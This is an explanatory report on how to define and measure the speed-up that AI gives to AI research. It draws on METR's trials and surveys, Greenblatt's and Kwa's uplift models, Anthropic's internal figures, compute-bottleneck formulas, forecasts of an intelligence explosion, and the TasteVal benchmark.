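In the with-AI case, Greenblatt's definition also gives people a reasonable amount of time, such as six months, to fit a new AI into their work. Redwood Research estimates that the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 1.4x at the start of 2026 to 1.6x by April, partly because people had learned to use the tools better and changed how they worked. Measuring g1 in the week a model arrives would miss some of the gain from adaptation and make the multiplier too low.

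### When people would never have got there

The multiplier is the number of weeks a project would need without AI to match one week of its progress with AI. This definition works only if the project could eventually make the same progress without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that AIs will one day make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. No number of weeks without AI would then be enough, so the multiplier would be infinite.

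They say they aren't sure how to handle this. In their scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000x by 2035, and they suggest reading such a number as a kind of average. The multiplier might be 1,000x in some domains, much higher in others, and infinite in others.

An ordinary average of the multipliers can't be a million, because one infinite value makes it infinite. Averaging the unaided project's pace as a fraction of the AI's pace avoids this, because a domain where people would make no progress counts as zero. Suppose the multiplier is 1,000x in one domain out of a thousand and infinite in the other 999. The average fraction is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one millionth, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1,000,000x. This assumes that progress in one domain can make up for a lack of progress in another. If the project needs a discovery from every domain, people alone would never finish it,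 and the multiplier is infinite.

Comparing growth rates avoids the problem as long as unaided researchers make any progress. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every week with AI and every year without it, the multiplier would be 52, even if people would never find some of the algorithms that AI found. The two ways of defining the multiplier agree only while developers with and without AI could reach the same results.

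An infinite multiplier would also break the forecast, which divides the time humans would need without AI by the multiplier. For the last step to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median of 95 years of human work and an 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. They think the upper end is probably too high. But if people would never complete the step, both numbers in the division would be infinite, and the forecast would give no date. Kokotajlo and Lifland put little effort into estimating how high the multiplier eventually goes, because their story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000x.

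Very large ratios can also arise in ordinary work. METR calls tasks "Cadillac tasks" if people would never have done them without AI because they took too long, but now do them in large quantities. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. A task that someone lacks the skills to do may take them unlimited time without AI, yet the result may be worth very little.

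### METR's attempts to observe work without AI

METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, had 16 participants. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published an update on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The second trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. In both trials, developers submitted their own tasks before METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

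| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR calls its new data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. The main problem was that a growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed those who expected the most from it. Among the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Losing these developers and tasks makes the estimated speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150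 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective and lowered the estimate further.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again make the speed-up look too small.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Counting the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was, while leaving out time spent supervising the agent would make it look faster. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. The time savings would overstate AI's benefit if the code written with it was sloppier, and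 understate the benefit if that code came with extra tests or documentation.

Some developers had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit the agents, so the time saved on those tasks probably overstates the gain in value. The trial also took AI away one task at a time from people who were used to having it. This is more like suddenly losing AI than working in a company organised without it, so the speed-up is probably larger than the long-run figure would be.

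METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds on the speedup from AI. Selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority includes the heaviest users of AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more. The +19% and −18% results don't cover the same group of developers, since only 10 of the original 16 came back.

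METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also have each developer work either always with AI or always without it. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. For a future survey, METR suggests asking people what they would accept in return for losing AI, and then taking it away from some of them for a month.

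A trial could instead withhold only the newest model, which would be much less demanding for participants. Researchers could then multiply the ratios from several such trials to estimate the multiplier relative to no AI, but the errors would compound. If each of five trials gave a ratio 10% too low, the combined multiplier would be 41% too low.

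## What "more productive with AI" can mean

When engineers say that AI makes them four times as productive, they could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without it. They could also mean that their employer would need four engineers without AI to replace one who has it, or that their work is worth four times as much as it would be without AI. These three numbers can differ for the same person in the same week.

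*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 Redwood Research post, separates four meanings of uplift. METR's surveys add another, value uplift.

| Measure | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does with AI? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger would the staff have to be, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does with AI? |
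| Current-work speed-up | How many times longer would the work people are doing now have taken without AI? |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable is a worker's total output because of AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the tasks, or of the lines of code, comes from AI? |

Serial labour acceleration covers everything people do at work, including meetings, thinking and writing. At 4x, the imagined employees do four hours of work every hour, without burning out. In the parallel version, the imagined new employees have the same range of skills as the existing ones and already know the company, so the number leaves out the cost of hiring and training them.

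### Faster staff and more staff

Greenblatt considers a parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial acceleration of the same size. When each step depends on the result of the one before, people who work ten times faster can still finish each step ten times sooner, but ten times as many people can't. A larger group also has to divide up the work and keep its members informed, and several of them may have the same idea.

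Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks. For 20 of those weeks, the steps have to follow one another, so a second person can't help. The other 80 weeks of work can be split up. Someone ten times faster finishes the project in 10 weeks. Ten people at normal speed need 20 weeks for the sequential steps and 8 for the rest, or 28 in total. Multiplying the staff by ten therefore makes the project only about 3.6 times as fast, even if coordination takes no time.

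If AI also cut this project to 28 weeks, its parallel labour acceleration would be 10x and its serial labour acceleration 3.6x. Both figures would be correct, so a company that reports only "the equivalent of ten times the staff" may be describing a fairly modest gain in speed.

### How the mix of tasks changes the answer

AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, and people respond by doing more of the tasks it speeds up most. The gain then depends on whether you measure it on the old mix of tasks or the new one.

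Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them coding and 20 thinking about what to try next. AI makes her coding ten times faster and doesn't help with the thinking. The work that used to take her a week now takes 22 hours, 2 of coding and 20 of thinking, so she does it 40 / 22, or about 1.8, times as fast.

But she keeps working after those 22 hours. If she still spends 20 hours coding and 20 hours thinking, she now does coding that used to take 200 hours. Without AI, this week's output would have taken her 220 hours instead of 40, or 5.5 times as long.

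How much more valuable her output has become depends on how well extra code makes up for a lack of extra thinking. A common assumption in economics is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which with equal weights is

output = coding^0.5 × thinking^0.5

Ten times as much coding and the same amount of thinking multiply output by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and thinking, so when coding takes a tenth of the time it used to, she does best to produce ten times as much code relative to thinking. She does this by keeping her hours at 20 for coding and 20 for thinking.

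The three results answer different questions:

- She could do her old work 1.8 times as fast. A trial would find this if it gave her the tasks she did before she had AI.
- Her current-work speed-up is 5.5x. She would report this if someone asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI.
- Her value uplift is 3.2x. Her serial labour acceleration is also 3.2x, because without AI she would have to both code and think 3.2 times as fast to produce as much.

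The value uplift must lie between the other two, as long as she spends her time well and doubling the same mix of work doubles its value. It is at least 1.8 because she could keep her old mix and do 1.8 times as much of it. It is at most 5.5 because she would need 220 hours, or 5.5 weeks, to produce this week's output without AI. Her old mix was the most valuable she could manage without AI, so 5.5 weeks of it would be worth at least as much as this week's output.

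Real tasks can fall between the old mix and the new one. METR thinks this is plausible for its two trials with open-source developers, which makes the trial results harder to interpret.

### Why AI doing 90% of the work is not a 10x speed-up

AI would make people ten times as fast if it took over tasks that fill 90% of their time and needed none of their attention. In practice, people have to explain the tasks and check the results. If AI takes over 36 hours of a 40-hour week but people spend 12 hours instructing and checking it, the same work takes them 16 hours, a 2.5x speed-up.

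The 90% may also refer to only part of the job. The researcher in the illustration could hand over 90% of her coding and still have 20 hours of thinking to do. Even if she spent no time on instructions, she would be back at 1.8x. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar limit at Anthropic. As Claude wrote more of the code, reviewing it became the constraint. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time.

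AI can also reach a high share of tasks by doing extra work. If people work as before while AI completes nine minor tasks for each of theirs, AI does 90% of the tasks. But if each minor task is worth a hundredth as much as a human one, total value rises by only 9%.

Anthropic published a share of this kind in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it does most of the task after a person gives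 it a broad instruction, and the person oversees the work.

Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

You can't convert the 26% into a speed-up without knowing how much time those tasks used to take, how much supervision they need, and whether anyone would have done them without AI. If those tasks once took 26% of staff time and now took none, staff would do their old work 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Supervision would lower that figure, but AI also helps with most of the other 74%, which could raise the speed-up well above 1.35x.

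The rating method has problems too. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The exact share may be unreliable, but the rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in how people at Anthropic work.

### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

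Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day, another figure that people might mistake for a speed-up. In July 2026, Kwa published a note with METR on what the eightfold rise implies about serial labour acceleration, which he calls researcher uplift. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas formula. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and M the factor by which code output has risen. If AI doesn't help with anything else, researcher uplift is

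U = M^β

He sets β at 0.5, roughly the median value that people he asks find reasonable. With M = 8, this gives U = 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

The result is sensitive to β, and Kwa says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. U would be 2 if coding had taken a third of researchers' time, and 3.5 if it had taken 60%.

Kwa then lets the elasticity of substitution, σ, take values other than 1. With a low σ, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. With a high σ, they are more like butter and margarine. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after, then

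U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe g, only M. The two differ because researchers change how long they spend coding, and Kwa derives the relationship

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For any value of σ, the two equations together determine g and U. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, he gets these results:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
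|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Uplift hardly changes across the table because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have cut the time they spend coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved most of their time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the extra code.

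Very low values of σ don't fit the data. If σ were 0, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the freed half of the week would only let them do twice as much other work, so code output could at most double. Kwa also doubts that coding has become more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on it, which makes values below 0.5 unlikely.

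This is why he prefers data on code output to data on coding speed. If you know only that coding has become ten times as fast, as in the earlier illustration, U could be anything from 2.3x at σ = 0.5 to 5.5x at σ = 2. Knowing that output rose eightfold narrows the range to 2.75x to 2.91x.

The narrow range is partly luck, as Kwa points out, because σ has almost no effect on U when M is near e² (about 7.4), and 8 is close to that. If code output rose 20x, the same range of σ would give estimates from 3.4x to 6.0x (arithmetic), so the method will become less precise if output keeps growing.

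#### Is all the new code worth as much as the old?

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before AI, which is doubtful. AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa models this by setting the speed-up for high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, he gets an uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x.

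This version seems slightly inconsistent. Kwa weights the two kinds of code by the time researchers used to spend on each, but unless those times were equal, these weights imply that researchers would have done better to divide their time differently. Weights that make the old division the best one give 2.4x to 2.8x (arithmetic), so the correction doesn't change his conclusion.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4x. His model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

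He doubts that wordier code explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later rise should be real. But he concedes that researchers who produce code too fast to read it might let it become more bloated.

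Some of the extra code may do new things that hardly matter, as with "Cadillac tasks". Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun, which would break the assumption that they divide their time optimally. Changes in who counts as a contributor could also distort the average, since Anthropic includes anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to matter much.

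Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he estimates the real increase is closer to 2.5x. That would be an uplift of about 1.6x by Kwa's simple formula. Rush also thinks no single metric can show what is happening at this stage.

With β = 0.5, U is above 2 only if useful code output has more than quadrupled. If half the lines add nothing, there is no longer a case for an uplift above 2x from coding alone, and Rush's guesses imply an even larger discount. However, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other research work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. His central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that AI has not doubled its overall pace, because overall progress also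 depends on compute.

### What workers report

Academics and PhD students were the largest group in METR's survey, with 129 of the 349 respondents. Another 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. METR asked about value and speed separately. For value, it used the questions about months of work and copies of the respondent, and a third about what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI.

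The medians for value were between 1.4x and 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. You would expect speed to be higher if people use AI for extra tasks that aren't worth much. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That person could claim a 3.9x speed-up (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if nobody much needed the website.

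The answers to the value questions were less consistent than METR had hoped. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that half the value would have remained without AI, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because work is hard to divide among people, but the results did not clearly show this. Respondents may not have considered the difference between serial and parallel help.

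The respondents were also not a representative sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200.

METR examined seven people who had claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. Two of them had done public work with AI, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew that developers in the early-2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect, or they may have overcorrected.

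As a rough check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of a month's salary. This suggests that respondents value the tools, but METR considers it weak evidence because it had to use an AI model to estimate salaries and because much of the value of someone's work goes to their employer.

#### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic's surveys have been smaller and less detailed. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people. METR considers their answers consistent with the 2x in its own survey. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Opus 4.6, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

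The Slack poll of 130 staff about Claude Mythos Preview gave a geometric mean of about 4x. (The geometric mean averages multiplicative factors, so an answer of 2x and one of 8x average to 4x.)

Greenblatt objects that Anthropic published almost no details of this survey, such as what it meant by productivity or how long people spent on their answers. If the 4x meant serial labour acceleration, his median estimate for when AI will automate coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. He thinks this reading is very unlikely, and that employees who have considered the question in detail would give a much lower number.

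METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would make the 4x a current-work speed-up. In METR's survey, value uplift was between 47% and 67% of the reported speed-up. If the same proportions held at Anthropic, 4x in speed would mean 1.9x to 2.7x in value. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's staff do different work and have better models, but it shows that 4x needn't contradict much lower estimates of value.

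In a November 2026 METR report, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave an average estimate of around 12 times their productivity without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That is about twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't equal the acceleration of a whole company.

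METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who make decisions about AI tools and may be less biased about the gains. Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who understand the different measures and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. Their answers would probably be more precise than those from a Slack poll, but people who follow the same forecasting debates may share the same mistakes.

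### Time savings estimated from work records

Companies can examine what their workers did with AI and estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, which gives a current-work speed-up. This avoids having to ask the workers.

In one such study, METR used 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised the agent's side of each long transcript, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the same work, excluding failed attempts and time spent setting up the agents. METR divided that estimate by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

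The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff had become, for several reasons:

- People use the agent where they expect it to help. Someone who codes with it for four hours at 4x and spends the other four hours in meetings gets only 2.5x over the whole day.
- The staff would not have done some of the tasks without AI. In a sample of eight code changes from one person, such tasks accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.
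- An expert in a particular kind of task needs less time than the generic engineer whom the model had to imagine.
- The model tended to give higher estimates than people did. METR had only 34 human estimates to compare, and the model was typically within a factor of two or three of them.

The method of counting time could add to the overestimate, because someone who spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing adds little or nothing to the measured time.

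The person with the largest time savings also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. In METR's trials, developers completed one task at a time, so the trials may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel. But the extra tasks that people hand to parallel agents may be less valuable.

Epoch AI adapted the method to public code. It studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's repository for Codex, a coding agent, using changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models read a description and a sample of each change and estimated how long the change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Epoch took the median estimate for each change, then added up the hours for each contributor and day.

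In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than any engineer could do in a day without help. The share was 2.0% a year earlier and fell to 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 before rising again. The earliest quarter had only 101 contributor-days.

Epoch doesn't turn these figures into a multiplier. Its models' estimates agreed closely on which changes were bigger but not on the number of hours. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch worked from code changes instead of full transcripts, so METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't apply to Epoch's figures.

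Epoch also assigns each change to the days on which the contributor saved work to the repository. If someone works on a change for three days but saves it only on the last, Epoch counts all the hours on that day. An engineer without AI could therefore seem to have done 24 hours of work in a day. This affects the trend less, unless contributors began saving their work less often. The rise from 2.0% to 8.2% is therefore better evidence that the speed-up grew than either figure is of how large it was.

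## How faster researchers turn into faster progress

A company whose researchers work four times as fast will usually make progress less than four times as fast. Researchers learn mainly from experiments, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten the time a training run takes on a given set of chips. Suppose a team spends four days preparing each experiment and four days waiting for it to finish. If AI makes the preparation four times as fast, the cycle shrinks from eight days to five, and the team runs 1.6 times as many experiments.

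Companies already avoid some of this waiting by running one team's experiments while another team writes code. But if the chips are always busy, faster staff can't run more experiments of the same size. They can only learn more from each hour of compute, for instance by catching a bug before a run starts or realizing that a smaller run would answer the question. The multiplier depends on how much this extra care can make up for a shortage of compute.

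### Two formulas for research output

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from an easy case. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and also had X times as much experiment compute, research would go X times as fast, leaving aside diminishing returns. A formula whose exponents add up to 1 has this property, and his best guess is

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, and labour and compute are both expressed as multiples of their starting levels. If compute is unchanged, a 4x labour acceleration makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, overall AI progress is then about 1.75 times as fast.

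Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, the same 4x would become 2.6x or 1.5x for algorithms, and 2.1x or 1.3x for total progress (my calculation). So people who accepted the 4x could still disagree about whether AI had doubled the company's pace.

His formula also assumes that labour can always make up for compute to some extent, so progress has no upper limit. A constant-elasticity formula drops that assumption:

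progress = [0.55 × labour^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45 × compute^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. Below 1, the two substitute poorly, and at σ = 0.5 it simplifies to

progress = 1 / (0.55 / labour + 0.45 / compute)

The team that waits for its experiments spends 55% of its time on human work and 45% waiting. Even if the human work took no time, progress could be at most 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast.

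| Labour acceleration | Greenblatt's best guess | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 2.6x | 1.7x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.0x | 5.0x | 2.0x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 4.0x | 25.1x | 2.2x |

The first row is Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April 2026. At that level, his best-guess formula and the one with σ = 0.5 give almost the same result (1.27x and 1.24x), so measuring today's pace would hardly help to choose between them. At 100x they differ by a factor of almost six. Greenblatt expects something like his formula to hold while labour and compute grow by less than about 30x, and thinks the relationship might be quite different beyond that.

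### What company spending says about substitution

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond to a 10% fall in the relative price of compute by using about 20% more of it per employee, σ is about 2. If they hardly change the amount of compute per employee, σ is close to zero.

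Their first model gave σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more compute, so experiments became more expensive relative to staff even though compute became cheaper. This model gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

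With the weights used above, making labour 100 times as fast would speed up progress about 41-fold if σ is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero (arithmetic). Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. The first has better supporting data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

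The data are thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest gap is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year.

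This is a particular problem for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The fixed ratio also puts the same data series on both sides of the equation, so the nearly perfect fit is weak evidence for the model.

They repeated the analysis using only recent years, excluding 2024, using only DeepMind, and calculating prices in other ways. The second model's estimates stayed near or below zero in every case. The first model's estimates mostly stayed well above 1, but one way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to mean much.

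The paper does show why σ matters so much for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next proportional improvement easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, but his σ describes substitution between tasks, and his model leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

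#### Asking researchers about compute

Another approach is to ask researchers how they would cope with less compute. Someone who works 30 times as fast on the same chips has a thirtieth as much compute for each unit of work. So if you know what fraction of their normal pace researchers would keep with a thirtieth of their compute, you can multiply that fraction by 30 to estimate how much progress would speed up if researchers worked 30 times as fast.

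Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. Researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 22% by 30 gives roughly 7x. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar 6.5x for the same case, but the agreement depends on lowering 60% to 40%. Extrapolating directly from 60% works out to about 14x.

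The six researchers also said that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula can't fit both answers with a single exponent on compute, since the loss of compute implies 0.22 and the gain implies 0.07. You would expect this asymmetry if labour and compute substitute poorly, because people with no spare time can't make much use of extra compute. But both answers come from six people whose work needs less compute than most.

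### Amdahl's law and the choice of experiments

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier with code review at Anthropic, turns the bottleneck argument into a formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

With p = 0.55, this is the same as the formula with σ = 0.5. Critics of AI 2027 use the law to argue that large multipliers are impossible, because some parts of research, such as gathering data from people, will stay slow. If such a task takes up 10% of the work, research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast.

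Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law limits how quickly a company can get through a given set of tasks, but progress also depends on which tasks it chooses. If their hypothetical AI that only helps to choose experiments saves no time but lets the company learn three times as much from each experiment, progress is three times as fast.

The reply is logically correct. How much it matters depends on how much better anyone could be at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x, with about 3.25x from research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually improve on the best humans by a factor of 1,000 or more by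 choosing better experiments. They extrapolate this from their small survey, mainly because they see no sign of returns levelling off among the best people.

#### From 100x faster coding to a 5x multiplier

Their estimate for an AI that matches the best human coder shows the bottleneck and the ways around it together. By definition, this AI does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the combined effect on coding at about 100x. Then they ask what a company could do with almost unlimited code when it has no more chips than before:

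| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the compute to the most valuable project at any time | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies of one AI share | 0.8x to 1x |

The first row needs explaining. Today, a team given all of the company's compute instead of a fifth might go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If writing code took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might go five times as fast. It would then make sense for the company to concentrate its compute on the best project.

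Multiplying the ranges together gives 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5x. They note that their list leaves out some gains, such as help with choosing experiments, and may miss some bottlenecks.

Greenblatt's exponent gives a rough check on the 5x. If coding was half of research work and AI makes it 100 times as fast, Kwa's simple formula gives a labour acceleration of 100^0.5, or 10x. Applying Greenblatt's exponent gives a progress multiplier of 10^0.55, or about 3.5x. The 5x is higher but plausible, given how uncertain both exponents are. It is also more than twice the 2.2x ceiling at σ = 0.5, so anyone who accepts that ceiling must think Kokotajlo and Lifland overestimate how much compute good engineering can save.

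Estimating several gains separately and multiplying them may count some of the same saving twice. For example, a company that already runs smaller experiments has less compute left to waste. One reason to suspect this double counting is that the same method gave 417x for an AI that matches the best researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and relied instead on surveys, which pointed to about 25x.

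### TasteVal: measuring the choice of experiments

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI was at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested part of this skill directly by measuring how much compute models and human experts each needed to reach a given result on a research problem.

Two AI agents divide the work to keep the choice of experiments separate from coding ability. The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next, but it can't run code for experiments. A second agent, the Coder, carries out each experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, even when the Researcher is human.

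TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published one they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good-quality text as well as possible. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

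The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the baseline attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2, so its better taste counts the same as having chips that are twice as fast.

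Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023, with six attempts per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. It would therefore need about 17 chip-hours to match 40 hours of the expert's experiments. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

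The final scores, by contrast, doubled relative to the expert's every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching the results a good researcher would find, but their best results have improved more slowly. Companies save a lot of compute either way, but if the next advance requires a result that experts don't reach, the slower trend may be the better guide to progress.

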